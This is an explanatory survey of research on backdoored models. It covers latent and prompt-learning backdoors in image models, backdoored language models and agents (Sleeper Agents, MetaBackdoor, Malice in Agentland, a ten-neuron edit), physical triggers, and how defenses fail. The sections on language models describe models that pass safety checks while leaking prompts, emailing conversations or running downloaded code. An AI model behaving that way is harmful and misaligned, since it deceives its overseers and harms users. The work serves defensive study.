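An attacker who publishes a model for download controls its training, so they do not need to get poisoned examples past anyone's filters. But they lose control of the model once a user downloads it, and most users change a model before deploying it. The experiments in this area therefore mainly test whether a backdoor survives those changes.

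### Why adaptation removes an ordinary backdoor

Few organisations have the data or computing power to train a large image model from scratch. VGG-Face, a face recognition model that Yao used, was trained on 2.6 million photographs. A company that wants to recognise its own employees will usually download such a model (the teacher) and use a modest number of photographs to adapt it into a model for its own task (the student). This is called transfer learning.

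A neural network is a stack of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The last layer outputs a score for each possible class. In transfer learning, the developer copies every layer of the teacher except the last, adds a new last layer for their own classes, and trains the result on their own data. They usually freeze the early layers, meaning that training doesn't change those layers' weights. Yao cites tutorials from Google and Facebook that recommended training only the last layer.

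An ordinary backdoor connects a trigger to one of the model's classes. An attacker who wants to pass as an employee of the company has no class to connect the trigger to, because the teacher does not recognise that employee. The developer also discards the teacher's last layer, and Yao confirmed in experiments that transfer learning erases such backdoors. The attacker would have to wait until the company had finished adapting the model and then tamper with the company's own copy before it went into use.

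### How a latent backdoor works

The latent backdoor, which Yao's dissertation adopted from *Regula Sub-rosa* (2019), links the trigger to an intermediate representation instead of a class. This representation is the list of numbers that a middle layer produces for an image.

In one of Yao's examples, the attacker wants a face recognition system at Tesla to mistake them for Elon Musk. The teacher has no class for Musk, so the attacker adds one, trains the model so that any face with the trigger produces nearly the same numbers at a chosen middle layer as a photograph of Musk does, and then removes the class. No input can now make the teacher output "Musk", so testing its outputs does not reveal the backdoor. If Tesla later adds Musk as a class, its own training connects those numbers with Musk in the last layers, which completes the backdoor.

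Let f be the frozen layers and g the layers that the developer trains, so that the student's output for an image x is g(f(x)). If f produces the same output for an image of a stranger wearing the trigger as for an image of Musk, then g must give the same answer for both, however the developer trains it. In practice the two outputs of f are only very similar, so g could in principle be trained to distinguish them, but the developer has no images with the trigger to train it on.

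The attacker has to guess that the student model will include the target class and that its developer will freeze the layers up to the one the attacker chose. The attacker can influence the developer's choice by recommending in the teacher model's instructions how many layers to freeze. But a single teacher passes the backdoor on to every student that meets both conditions, possibly years later.

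The attacker also has less choice of trigger than in *BadNets*. In Yao's traffic sign experiment, randomly generated patterns worked less than 20% of the time and plain colours less than 5.5%. Only a pattern computed for the target class worked reliably, so a latent backdoor is somewhat more like an adversarial example.

### Traffic signs, irises and politicians

Yao first ran four laboratory tests in which the attacker's images of the target came from the same collection as the student's training data. In three of them, the teacher and the student classified different handwritten digits, German and American traffic signs, or different people's faces. In the fourth, the teacher recognized faces and the student recognized irises. Yao then repeated three of the four tests with images of the target from other sources, which a real attacker would probably have to use.

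For traffic signs, the researchers photographed American stop signs with smartphones. For irises, they cropped the eyes from five photographs of the target found online, and eight volunteers photographed their own irises for the student's training data. For faces, they imagined an attacker who targets likely future presidents and waits for one of them to take office. They collected ten low-resolution photographs of each of nine politicians from a web search, and trained the student on frames from videos of members of Congress.

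| Test | Success rate with several images of the target | Average success rate with one image |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, same source | 96.6% | 46.6% |
| Traffic signs, same source | 100% | 70.1% |
| Faces, same source | 100% | 92.4% |
| Irises, same source | 100% | 78.6% |
| Traffic signs, attacker's own photographs | 100% | 67.1% |
| Irises, photographs found online | 90.8% | 77.1% |
| Politicians, photographs found online | 99.8% | 90.0% |

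Changing the source made little difference except for irises. The success rate stayed close to 100% when targeting up to three politicians at once but fell to 60% with all nine.

In these attacks, which Yao calls real-world, only the images of the target came from the real world. The researchers added the trigger digitally, as a square of pixels covering 4% of the image.

The backdoor also lowered accuracy on clean inputs in one of the laboratory tests. Student models made from the backdoored face teacher were 91.8% accurate on these inputs, against 97.4% for those made from the clean teacher. Yao considers the two results comparable, though the students of the backdoored teacher made about three times as many mistakes. A developer who had only the backdoored teacher would have had no clean one to compare it with.

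### Four defenses against latent backdoors

Yao tried four defenses on the face recognition task. Neural Cleanse, the trigger-inversion defense from the same dissertation, found nothing in the teacher, which has no class for it to search. In the student, where the backdoor was complete, it reconstructed a pattern very different from the real trigger. Yao argues that this is because Neural Cleanse searches for a path from the input to a class, while this attack manipulates the model only as far as a middle layer.

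Fine-Pruning, a removal method that deletes neurons that matter little for ordinary inputs and then retrains the model, began to weaken the backdoor only after it had removed a quarter of the neurons. Removing enough neurons to stop the attack severely reduced the model's accuracy. Blurring every image before passing it to the student model worked somewhat better, because the attack needs a precise pattern. But when Yao blurred the images enough to bring the attack's success rate below 20%, accuracy on clean images fell below 65%.

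Training more layers was the defense that worked. The attacker had used the 14th of the teacher's 16 layers, and the attack's success rate fell to zero when the developer's training changed any earlier layer. The developer does not know which layer the attacker used, so the safest choice is to train them all. But developers use transfer learning because they have little data, and a model that trains every layer on little data learns the peculiarities of its few examples and becomes less accurate on new images.

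Yao's attacker could not easily escape this defense by targeting an earlier layer. In all four laboratory tasks, the attack became much weaker when Yao moved it to any layer before the last two or three, although an attacker with more data and computing power might do better. Yao therefore suggests that developers try the attack on their own downloaded copy, find the earliest layer at which it works, and train that layer and all later ones. This would be a sensible precaution for a company with a machine learning team, but a company that followed a tutorial is unlikely to take it.

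### When the user leaves the weights alone

In visual prompt learning, the user trains only a prompt, in this case a frame of pixels around each image. A fixed table translates the downloaded model's original classes into the new ones. With the right frame, a model trained on everyday objects can sort satellite photographs by land use. The downloaded model, called the backbone, does not change, so the user's training cannot erase anything in it.

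A backdoor still has to work with a frame the attacker has never seen. In *BadBone*, Yang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had the attacker imitate the user's prompt learning and train the backbone to respond when a frame and the trigger occur together. They tested three image models on three new tasks: sorting small photographs of objects, reading house numbers and classifying satellite images. The trigger was a white square covering about 0.2% of the image.

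With ResNet50, a widely used design, the attack success rate was 98.66% for objects, 99.19% for house numbers and 96.92% for satellite images. Clean models assigned 11% to 23% of the same triggered images to the target class. The attack also worked when the user chose a patch on the image instead of a frame around it.

On the user's task, classifying photographs of objects, the backdoored model had a clean accuracy of 91.04%, compared with 51.58% for ResNet50 without the backdoor, because the attacker had trained it on similar images. A user who compared several models on their own task would therefore have picked the one with the backdoor. Accuracy on the model's original task fell from 76.15% to 72.03%, so a user who checked it against the published figure for ResNet50 might have become suspicious.

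This attacker knows a lot about the user. In the main experiments, Yang and colleagues split each data set in half and gave one half to the attacker and the other to the user. They argue that companies which supply models often know what their customers intend to do with them. They then tested a smaller model, ResNet18, that the attacker had prepared with other data. When the attacker used a different collection of photographs with similar classes, the success rate was 97.64% and clean accuracy was as high as that of a model without a backdoor. When the attacker guessed wrongly and used faces sorted by gender, the success rate was still 79.26%, but clean accuracy fell to 11.50%. Random guessing among ten classes gives 10%, so no user would have kept this model. The 79.26% may not show that the trigger worked, since a model that puts most images in the target class with or without the trigger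 would also have a high success rate.

The user must also follow the attacker's table of classes. Yang and colleagues concede that the attack may work less well otherwise, but they expect inexperienced users to follow the provider's advice.

They tested six defenses on models backdoored for the object task. Neural Cleanse and ABS, which both try to reconstruct triggers, classified all six backdoored models as clean. MNTD, which trains a set of classifiers on examples of clean and backdoored models, flagged both models of one design. For each of the other four models, between 2% and 40% of its classifiers flagged the model. MNTD needed 400 example models trained for this purpose.

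Yang and colleagues attribute the detectors' failure to the backdoor staying dormant unless a learned prompt and the trigger are both present. This does not fully account for the failure, because they ran the detectors on the models with the prompt in place. Part of their evidence for dormancy is that without a prompt, the backdoored ResNet50 misclassified 24.16% of triggered images, exactly as many as the clean model. But they also report that the backdoored model misclassified about 28% of ordinary images in the same task. Unless the trigger made the model more accurate, one of the two figures must be wrong.

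Three of the six defenses try to remove a backdoor. NAD retrains a copy of the model on clean images, then uses the copy to correct the original. On ResNet50, it left the attack's success rate at 99.10% and reduced clean accuracy by about nine percentage points. D-BR failed to remove the backdoor from ResNet18 and cut clean accuracy from 77.52% to 13.94%. CLP did remove it, but clean accuracy fell to 52.10%, and Yang and colleagues count this as a failure too. A clean ResNet18 reached only 54.10% on this task, so CLP had mostly removed the extra accuracy that came with the attacker's training.

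### Language models and safety training

Developers who build on someone else's language model often train it further to make it safe or to fit it to a task. "Sleeper Agents" (Hubinger et al., 2024) tested whether safety training removes a backdoor already in the model. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), Hubinger and colleagues trained language models that behaved normally until a particular, often innocuous trigger appeared, and then pursued harmful aims.

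"Sleeper Agents" tested whether backdoors in language models survive the usual alignment training, which consists of supervised fine-tuning on good answers and reinforcement learning from human feedback, based on people's preferences. It also tested adversarial training, in which developers look for inputs that make the model misbehave and train it not to. The backdoors could persist through all three. Adversarial training sometimes made matters worse by teaching the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, so that they looked safe in evaluations while keeping the backdoor.

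The experiment showed that a developer cannot rely on safety training to remove backdoors from a model of unknown origin. It does not show how often anyone would plant one, because the researchers planted the backdoors themselves. Some backdoors are also less persistent, such as Souly and colleagues' German-switching backdoor, which slowly faded.

Agents give a surviving backdoor more ways to do harm, because they can act on a user's files and accounts. *Malice in Agentland* (2026) tested three kinds of attack, one that put a backdoor in the base model before the developer trained it as an agent and two that targeted the agent training itself. All three were effective on two standard sets of agent tasks. A small number of poisoned demonstrations made an agent leak confidential information about its user more than 80% of the time. Four guardrail models, separate models meant to detect harmful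 behaviour, failed to stop the leaks.

### Input length as a trigger

All the backdoors described so far need something added to the input. *MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) used the length of the input instead. A language model processes the tokens of a text in parallel, so it needs information about each token's position to distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". That information also indicates roughly how long the text is, so the model can learn to behave differently when the text is long.

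In this threat model, the attacker contributes examples to the data a company uses to fine-tune a language model, but does not edit the weights. The examples are ordinary texts whose length meets a chosen condition, paired with wrong answers. Wen and colleagues tested three kinds of condition: an exact length, a range of lengths and a minimum length. They began with a simple task, sorting news articles into four topics, and used four open-weight models with about 4 to 7 billion parameters.

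All the success rates were above 96%, while a clean model output the attacker's topic 25% of the time, as expected with four topics. Clean accuracy hardly changed. With only 90 poisoned examples, the success rate averaged about 91% but varied considerably between runs. Models from 270 million to 12 billion parameters learned the backdoor about equally well. The method also worked on a test of general knowledge, but it reduced clean accuracy on that test by about 5.6 percentage points, which a company might notice.

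To find out what activated the backdoor, the researchers changed the position numbers given to the model but not the text. They used texts of 30 to 60 tokens, which were too short to activate the backdoor because it required at least 90. When they doubled the spacing between positions, the model gave the attacker's answer 81.7% of the time, and when they tripled it, 100%. Adding the same amount to every position had no effect. The model was therefore responding to the distance between tokens, not the wording.

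Ordinary training data interferes with this trigger because it contains long texts with correct answers. When Wen and colleagues mixed in 100 such texts, the success rate fell to 78.12% with an exact-length trigger but only to 94.90% with a minimum-length trigger. They did not test more than 100, and a company's own data could easily contain thousands, so it is unclear whether the backdoor would still work.

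The researchers then planted a backdoor that makes a model reveal its system prompt, the hidden instructions that a company gives a chatbot. The model revealed prompts it had never seen in training, so it had learned a general rule rather than memorized a particular text. The attacker had set the backdoor to activate on messages of at least 64 tokens, but the model learned this threshold imprecisely. It revealed its prompt in 15% of cases at 60 tokens, and in every case only from 67 tokens on. An operator testing the chatbot with messages of ordinary length might well discover the backdoor by accident.

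Wen and colleagues tested whether the same backdoor would survive further fine-tuning. They had planted it while fine-tuning a model on programming tasks. When they fine-tuned the model again on clean news articles, the backdoor's success rate fell to about 40%. Accuracy on the news task was 91.55%, against 91.68% for a model without the backdoor, so the user would have seen nothing unusual. The success rate fell much more than was reported for latent backdoors, but an attacker who can send a chatbot as many messages as they like does not need every attempt to succeed.

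In the last experiment, the backdoor makes a chatbot email the conversation to the attacker once the conversation is long enough, so nobody has to send a trigger. The researchers simulated conversations with an innocent user and checked whether the model produced the command to email the conversation. It did so in 1% of conversations below 500 tokens, 37% of those between 500 and 700, and 75% of those above 700.

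The highest figure comes from only 32 conversations, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 58% and 87%. The researchers counted a leak as correct if the first 30 tokens matched the real conversation, which does not show that the rest of the conversation leaked. No email was sent, and a real system might ask the user for permission before sending one. For these reasons, Wen and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept.

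Wen and colleagues also tried three defenses, all of which worked poorly because they look for suspicious content. A filter that deletes unlikely words left the attack's success rate at 90.5% even in its strictest setting, and its small effect came from shortening the text. A scanner for backdoored language models did not detect the backdoor. A third method, which mixes other text into the input and checks whether the answer stays the same, worked only when the added text pushed the input past the attacker's minimum length. Wen and colleagues do consider the backdoor detectable, since a defender who thought of it could give the model the same request at several lengths and look for a sudden change in behaviour.

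### Pruning, distillation and quantization

Developers often shrink a model so that it will run on a phone or a cheap server. They can prune it by deleting neurons or weights that seem to contribute little, distill it by training a second model to imitate it, or quantize it by storing each weight less precisely. Any of these changes might damage a backdoor by accident.

Pruning does not reliably remove a backdoor. Before settling on Neural Cleanse, Yao tried deleting the neurons that were least active on clean images from a traffic sign model with an ordinary backdoor. Removing 78.1% of the neurons in the second-to-last layer reduced accuracy on clean images to 60.4%, but the attack still succeeded more than 82.3% of the time. Yao concluded that the same neurons may serve both the backdoor and the normal task. A developer who prunes a model to save memory would stop long before losing that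 much accuracy, so the backdoor would probably remain.

NAD, the defense that failed against Yang and colleagues' attack, uses a form of distillation in which the model being trained is the backdoored one, so it starts with the attacker's weights. In ordinary distillation, a second model can start from fresh weights and learn only from the backdoored model's behaviour on the developer's data. If the trigger never appears in that data, the second model has less opportunity to learn the backdoor, so NAD's failure is only weak evidence that ordinary distillation would fail too.

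Quantization could even help an attacker. Rounding changes every weight slightly, and an attacker who knows the rounding rule could in principle prepare a model that behaves normally at full precision and misbehaves after rounding. A user who tests only the full-precision model before installing a compressed version could therefore miss the attack.

### What tampering costs

Preparing a backdoored model takes little time or money. Yang and colleagues put a backdoor in a small image model in about 11.5 hours on one graphics processor. Demonstrations on language models have cost even less.

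In 2026 Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the security company Semgrep, fine-tuned an open-weight model to write insecure code. According to Digital Trends, ten poisoned examples were enough to make the model reliably produce code that lets an attacker run commands on someone else's machine. This took about an hour and cost less than $100. Larger models were easier to compromise than smaller ones.

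Paxton-Fear's ten examples can't be compared directly with the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues needed just to produce gibberish. She controlled the entire fine-tuning process, so nothing diluted or filtered her examples, whereas the attacker in Souly and colleagues' study hides documents among billions of tokens that somebody else has chosen.

In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, the security company AISLE tested a more selective backdoor, triggered by the task the model is given. The company fine-tuned five open-weight models of different designs with an adapter, a small set of extra weights that a developer can train without changing the original ones. When asked to change a file of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, the models put potentially malicious code into every answer. They behaved normally on every other task that AISLE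 tried. The attacker doesn't have to do anything once the model is in use, because the victims supply the trigger in the course of their work. These figures are AISLE's own.

Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a researcher at Microsoft, inserted a backdoor without training the model. TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* describes how he changed ten neurons in Nemotron-Terminal-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that works as an agent on a computer's command line. He chose neurons that are almost never active in normal operation and set their weights so that they respond to a trigger and force the model to write particular words.

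In one test, Papailiopoulos had the agent repair a web server. The agent worked normally for three turns. Then the server returned a common error message, which was the trigger, and the agent issued a command to download and run a program from elsewhere. Papailiopoulos said that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had worked out much of the technique after he asked it whether someone could backdoor a model without retraining it, so an attacker may not need much expertise. TechRadar describes a single successful run, gives no success rate, and does not mention whether the backdoor survives fine-tuning. Pruning might remove the backdoor, since pruning often starts with the least active neurons.

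The table sets these demonstrations beside the attacks from the research papers.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Reported effort | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent backdoor (Yao) | Control of the teacher, images of the target, and a user who freezes enough layers | 50 or fewer images of the target in the laboratory tests | 90.8% to 100% with several images from other sources |
| *BadBone* (Yang and colleagues) | Control of the backbone, images like the user's, and a user who follows the table of classes | About 11.5 hours on one processor | 96.9% to 99.2% with ResNet50 |
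| *MetaBackdoor* (Wen and colleagues) | A place in the fine-tuning data | 90 examples | About 91% on average; about 40% for a different aim after further fine-tuning |
| Insecure code (Digital Trends) | A copy of the weights and a user who takes the altered version | Ten examples, under $100, about an hour | Insecure code, without a stated rate |
| Linux kernel (AISLE) | The same | One adapter | Every answer about the kernel |
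| Ten neurons (TechRadar) | The ability to change the weights that the victim will run | Ten neurons changed | One successful test |

For most of these attackers, the hard part is getting someone to use the altered model. Anyone can download an open-weight model, change it and publish it under a new name, but users have to prefer it to the original. The attacker could offer a version that is better at some popular task, as Yang and colleagues' backdoored models were, or break into the account of a publisher whom users already trust. Attackers can also hide a malicious program in a model file, and the program runs as soon as someone loads the file. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends ordinary malware scanners against such programs, but these scanners will not find a backdoor, because it is a behaviour that the model has learned rather than malicious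 code.

Users who have the original publisher's weights can protect themselves against some of these attacks by comparing them with the downloaded weights, which reveals even a change to ten neurons. This comparison is less useful when a third party openly offers a fine-tuned version of a model, because honest fine-tuning also changes the weights, and the comparison does not show what the changes do. If the original publisher planted the backdoor, as in the scenarios of Yao and of Yang and colleagues, the user has no clean copy to compare with.

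## Experiments on presenting the trigger to a deployed model

A backdoor does nothing until its trigger reaches the model. A camera sends its picture straight to the model, so the attacker has to show the camera a physical object instead of editing pixels. The object looks different in each picture because its apparent size changes with distance, its shape with the viewing angle and its colour with the light, and the camera may blur or compress the picture. The object also has to be something other people rarely carry. Yao adds that the attacker usually cannot test the finished model beforehand and that a person whose trigger fails may be arrested.

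### Ten volunteers and their accessories

Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, used a phone to take 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers, indoors and outdoors. The volunteers wore no trigger in 535 photographs. In the rest, they wore one of seven triggers: coloured dot stickers, sunglasses, a temporary face tattoo in outline, a filled-in tattoo, a piece of white tape, a bandana or clip-on earrings. Yao's dissertation also reports on the study, but lists nine triggers because it counts three earring designs separately.

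The attacker in this study can add falsely labelled photographs to the training data but has no influence on the training itself. For each object, the researchers photographed volunteers wearing it and labelled all the photographs with the name of one volunteer. They mixed these with ordinary photographs so that the poisoned ones, about 100 to 150, made up a quarter of the training set. They then adapted three face recognition models, which they had trained on well-known collections of faces, by retraining the last two layers. They repeated the procedure with each of the ten volunteers as the target.

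| Object | Success with VGG16 | Success with DenseNet | Success with ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot stickers | 100% | 96% | 98% |
| Sunglasses | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Tattoo, outline | 99% | 95% | 99% |
| Tattoo, filled in | 99% | 95% | 99% |
| White tape | 98% | 81% | 95% |
| Bandana | 98% | 98% | 99% |
| Earrings | 69% | 85% | 58% |
| Clean model, no trigger | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The last row is what would be expected by chance with ten people. Wenger and colleagues describe the effect on clean accuracy as negligible, which is true of VGG16 with every object except the earrings. With dot stickers, however, the clean accuracy of the other two models fell to 90%, compared with 99% or 100% for clean models.

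An attacker, such as a dishonest crowdworker, may be able to contribute photographs of only some of the people in a data set. To test this, the researchers added their ten volunteers to a public collection of 65 well-known people and chose a target from among the 65. Sunglasses, the bandana and both tattoos still worked 97% to 100% of the time, dots 85% and tape 68%. With up to 500 people in the data set, sunglasses and the bandana still worked more than 95% of the time. The attacker also doesn't have to photograph anyone wearing the object. When the researchers trained a model on ordinary portraits with pictures of sunglasses and bandanas pasted on, the real objects activated the backdoor about as well as the pasted ones.

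In all these tests, the person wearing the trigger was one of the ten volunteers the model had been trained to recognize. The results therefore apply most directly to an insider who wants to pass as a colleague. They don't show how well the trigger would work for a stranger.

### Why the earrings failed

Yao considered three explanations for the earrings' poor results and found evidence against two. The first was that this particular teacher, the model that the researchers adapted, was bad at detecting earrings, but earrings also did poorly with four other teachers. The second was that hair or movement sometimes hid the earrings. To test this, the researchers pasted the same yellow earrings onto every volunteer's ears, with nothing in front of them. Success fell from more than 70% to 41.0%, so hidden earrings were not the problem.

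The third explanation was the trigger's location. The researchers mapped which parts of a picture influenced a model's decision, and the maps highlighted the face whether or not the person wore earrings. They then edited the photographs to move the earrings to the middle of the face and the sunglasses and bandana down to the neck, and trained new models. With VGG16, the earrings' success rate rose from 69% to 99%, while the rate fell from 99% to 81% for the sunglasses and from 98% to 72% for the bandana.

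The results for DenseNet fit this explanation less well. Sunglasses at the neck still worked 100% of the time and the bandana 95%, but clean accuracy dropped to 82% and 64% respectively. Wenger and colleagues think that a model that makes little use of the trigger instead learns to associate facial features in the poisoned photographs with the target. Their backdoored models did tend to misidentify people without a trigger as the target. If they are right, a high success rate is weak evidence that the model has learned the trigger, and the owner would soon notice the mistakes.

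An attacker who wants to fool a face recognition camera therefore needs something on the face, such as dots, tape or a tattoo, which would attract a guard's attention. Earrings would hardly attract attention, but they are ruled out because they aren't on the face.

### Light, blur, compression and noise

Yao used editing software to set the test photographs to nine levels of brightness, and found almost no effect on the attack or clean accuracy, probably because the teacher model already handled different lighting well. However, the edited photographs may not have captured the shadows that real light casts on a face or its reflections off sunglasses.

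The researchers also blurred the photographs, compressed them and added the kind of noise that a cheap camera produces. All three lowered both the attack's success rate and clean accuracy. Blur and compression generally hurt clean accuracy more, while noise hurt the attack more, especially with the tattoos and the tape, though the bandana worked well under all three.

Wenger and colleagues write that the attack remains highly effective despite such distortions. Yao interprets the same results differently and expects most of the triggers other than the bandana to fail in practice unless the owner has set the system to reject poor pictures. An access system at a door may well meet that condition because it could take another picture of the person, which a street camera usually cannot do.

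The researchers came closest to a field test when they filmed volunteers wearing the bandana in new surroundings, with a different phone, and used a program to crop the faces from the video. The attack succeeded 95% of the time. The experiment was small and did not include an actual access system.

### Accidental activation

To see whether other objects would activate the bandana backdoor, the researchers photographed the volunteers in 26 common accessories, including hats, headbands, scarves, masks and jewellery. More than half of the accessories activated it over 50% of the time. Headbands and hats were among those that did so most often.

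The 26 accessories activated the sunglasses backdoor only 20% of the time on average, and only one of 15 other pairs of sunglasses ever activated it. This was luck, because three of the ten volunteers happened to wear eyeglasses in their ordinary photographs, so the model had learned that glasses alone do not indicate the target. When the researchers removed those three people and retrained the model, all 15 pairs activated the backdoor every time, and the average for the other accessories rose above 50%.

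An attacker can produce the same effect deliberately by adding correctly labelled photographs of people wearing similar objects. The researchers did this with five other bandanas, which made accidental activations much rarer but did not eliminate them. This method also requires the attacker to get more photographs into the training data and to guess what people will wear where the system operates.

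Yao suggests that a custom-made object would resemble fewer everyday things but attract more attention. Yao concludes that attacking a real face recognition system is much harder than earlier research implied, while Wenger and colleagues call physical backdoors a serious real-world threat. Their measurements are similar, so they disagree mostly about how much accidental activations and conspicuous triggers matter. Yao's view seems more convincing for a busy public place, where many people wear hats and headbands, but a backdoor in a small office might go unnoticed for a long time.

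### Defenses designed for digital triggers

Wenger and colleagues tested four published defenses on models with each of the six triggers that worked. Earlier tests of these defenses had used only digital triggers.

Neural Cleanse searches for a small change that sends every input to one class. It flagged 60% of the models with a dots backdoor, 30% of those with tape, 10% of those with sunglasses, and none of the others. Yao explains that it assumes a small trigger, but sunglasses and bandanas cover much of the face. In the dissertation's test, Neural Cleanse detected only the outline tattoo backdoor, which changes the picture least. But Wenger and colleagues found that it missed every model with that tattoo, so trigger size cannot fully explain the results.

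Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures both look for training examples that cause unusual activity inside the model, on the assumption that poisoned photographs activate different neurons from clean ones. With physical triggers, the activity overlapped considerably, with correlations between 0.33 and 0.86 (1 would be a perfect match). The researchers suggest that this is because everyday objects resemble things the model learned to recognize from clean photographs. Activation Clustering flagged 41% to 54% of the poisoned photographs and 58% to 74% of the clean ones, so it was more likely to flag a clean photograph than a poisoned one. Spectral Signatures found 41% to 45% of the poisoned photographs. After the researchers deleted those photographs and retrained the model, the attack's success rate dropped by less than 2%.

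STRIP, a run-time filter, blends each incoming picture with several clean ones. It relies on the trigger surviving the blending, so that the model keeps giving the attacker's answer. A bright square of pixels survives, but a pair of sunglasses fades, and the model's answers vary as they would for a clean picture. With its threshold set to flag 5% of clean inputs, STRIP caught only 11% to 41% of the pictures with a trigger.

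Yao tested Fine-Pruning instead of Spectral Signatures. Fine-Pruning assumes that the backdoor uses neurons that aren't needed for clean inputs. The attack weakened once Fine-Pruning had removed 60% to 80% of the neurons, and accuracy on clean inputs stayed high with up to 95% removed. But even at 95%, attacks using the bandana or the tape as the trigger could still succeed half the time. A defender who doesn't know the trigger also can't measure how much the attack has weakened, so can't tell when to stop pruning.

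Yao then designed a detector that examines only the training data. It uses a separate, clean face recognition model to sort the photographs into groups of similar faces. Normally, photographs labeled with the same name fall into the same group. If an attacker labels photographs of many people with one name, that name appears in many groups. The method identified all 12 poisoned data sets in Yao's test and cleared both clean ones. Two clean data sets are too few to estimate a false positive rate, and Yao expects more errors in data sets with more people. The method also depends on finding false labels, so a clean-label attack should evade it.

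### Objects already present in public data sets

Wenger and colleagues had to recruit volunteers because they knew of no public collection that showed the same object on many people. For other tasks, an attacker may find suitable pictures in large image collections, where an everyday object often appears next to things of many different classes. An attacker who can change the labels of those pictures could use the object as a trigger without staging or editing any photographs. *Natural Backdoor Datasets* (2022) studies such collections. These triggers differ from natural trojans, which a model learns without any attacker. Their drawback is that an object common enough to appear in so many pictures will probably also be common where the model operates, and will activate the backdoor by accident.

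The same work reviews earlier physical attacks, including one on lane detection in autonomous vehicles and others that use reflections or flickering light as the trigger, though the reflections were generated artificially. The work lists only one defense proposed specifically against physical triggers.

### Object detectors and moving cameras

A driving system is harder to attack than a camera at a door, because it has to find objects anywhere in the picture while the distance and angle keep changing. According to *DETOUR* (2026), a practical trigger against an object detector must be a visible, meaningful object that works at any size, from different viewing angles and anywhere in the picture. If the attacker always places the trigger in one part of the training pictures, it also works in neighbouring parts, but its effectiveness falls sharply farther away.

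Distance and angle cause similar problems. *Detector Collapse* (2024) tested printed and natural triggers by filming them from 1 to 5 metres away and at angles from 15 to 165 degrees, taking 100 consecutive frames in each region. Triggers with a fixed pattern became unreliable as the distance and angle changed, but a real basketball worked well throughout when the attacker trained the model to respond to a basketball's general features. *Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World* (2023) addresses the same problem by having the attacker train the detector on triggers of many sizes and with strong noise. This requires control of the training, which someone who only contributes pictures does not have.

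*Dangerous Cloaking* (2022) tested a backdoor that made a detector overlook anyone wearing a particular T-shirt, an ordinary one from a market. The researchers filmed 19 videos with about 11,800 frames in total and ran four popular detectors on them. They describe the attack as exceptionally robust to movement, distance, angle, lighting and the folding of the cloth. The attack assumes that the attacker either trains the model for the victim or supplies a model that the victim fine-tunes.

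The basketball and the T-shirt work well as triggers, but for the same reason, other people could set off the backdoor by accident. A model that recognises basketballs in general may respond to any child's ball, and anyone could have bought the same shirt. An owner who investigates why the system keeps missing certain pedestrians might find the backdoor, but only after innocent people have been put in danger.

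An attacker can reduce such accidents by controlling when the trigger is visible. In *FIGhost* (2025), the attacker marks a traffic sign with fluorescent ink and activates the ink with an ultraviolet lamp. The researchers drove a car past signs on a closed road with no pedestrians. The attack may fail when the lamp is more than 20 metres from the sign, so somebody has to be nearby with a lamp when the victim's car passes. The researchers evaluated the sign recognition model and not the vehicle as a whole.

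Some vehicles also use LiDAR, which measures distances with laser pulses and may not be affected by a picture that fools a camera. For *MOBA* (2025), researchers attached a "Baby on Board" sign to a vehicle and recorded about 500 pairs of camera images and laser scans, with the sign in different positions and at different distances. They again measured a single component, by counting how many objects vanished from the detector's output.

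### Whole driving systems

Two recent studies examine backdoors that affect a car's driving decisions, not just what it recognizes. In *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (2025), the trigger is a particular pattern of movement by nearby vehicles. The models are end-to-end driving agents, which turn what they observe directly into driving actions. Poisoning them with the chosen movements alone caused many false activations in ordinary traffic. The researchers reduced these with further training meant to make the backdoor respond only to the exact pattern, much as Wenger and colleagues had done with other bandanas. They tested the attack in simulation. On a real road, an attacker would need several drivers to coordinate their movements around the victim.

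*BadDreamer* (2026) attacks a world model, which predicts the next few seconds of video from what a car's camera has just recorded. When a rider in yellow appears in the recorded part, the poisoned model predicts a clear road, and the car's path planner fails to steer around the rider. The model still produces good predictions and plans on clips without the trigger, so ordinary tests may not reveal the problem. The experiments used recorded clips from a single front camera, so the car's decisions could not change the footage that followed. A real car would get a new view as it moved closer to the rider, and another chance to brake. The paper makes no claim about systems with several sensors or about planners that react to the results of their own actions.

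| Study | Trigger | Setting | What the researchers tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Dangerous Cloaking* (2022) | Shop-bought T-shirt | Real videos | Four object detectors |
| *Detector Collapse* (2024) | Basketball | Real scenes, 1 to 5 metres | Object detection |
| *FIGhost* (2025) | Fluorescent ink under a lamp | Closed road | Traffic sign recognition |
| *MOBA* (2025) | Sign on a vehicle | About 500 real recordings | LiDAR object detection |
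| *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks* (2025) | Movements of other vehicles | Simulation | A complete driving agent |
| *BadDreamer* (2026) | Rider in yellow | Recorded clips | Prediction and path planning, without feedback |

None of these studies tested a backdoor in the complete system of a real car. The studies that used real objects tested individual components, and those that tested driving decisions used simulated or recorded traffic. A complete system could be harder to attack, because it may combine several sensors and compare successive frames before it reacts. But an attacker might need only one bad decision at the wrong moment, so the component tests don't show whether a backdoor would work in a complete car.

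### Getting a trigger into a text

A language model takes text as input rather than a camera image, so an attacker can reproduce a trigger exactly, but they still need a way to get it into the text. Anyone who can use a chatbot can type the trigger, but the answer then goes to the attacker, which helps only if they want something from the model, such as confidential data or help it would normally refuse. To affect someone else, they have to put the trigger into a message or document that the victim's system will process. Attackers don't have to insert some triggers, such as the conversation length in MetaBackdoor.

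*Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers* (Wei, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack through customer service. The attacker publishes a backdoored model, and a company unknowingly uses it to process emails and support tickets. The attacker then sends the company a ticket written in a particular style. The model writes a normal reply but adds a sentence directing the reader to the attacker's website. An employee might forward the reply, or the company might save it as a template and send it to other customers.

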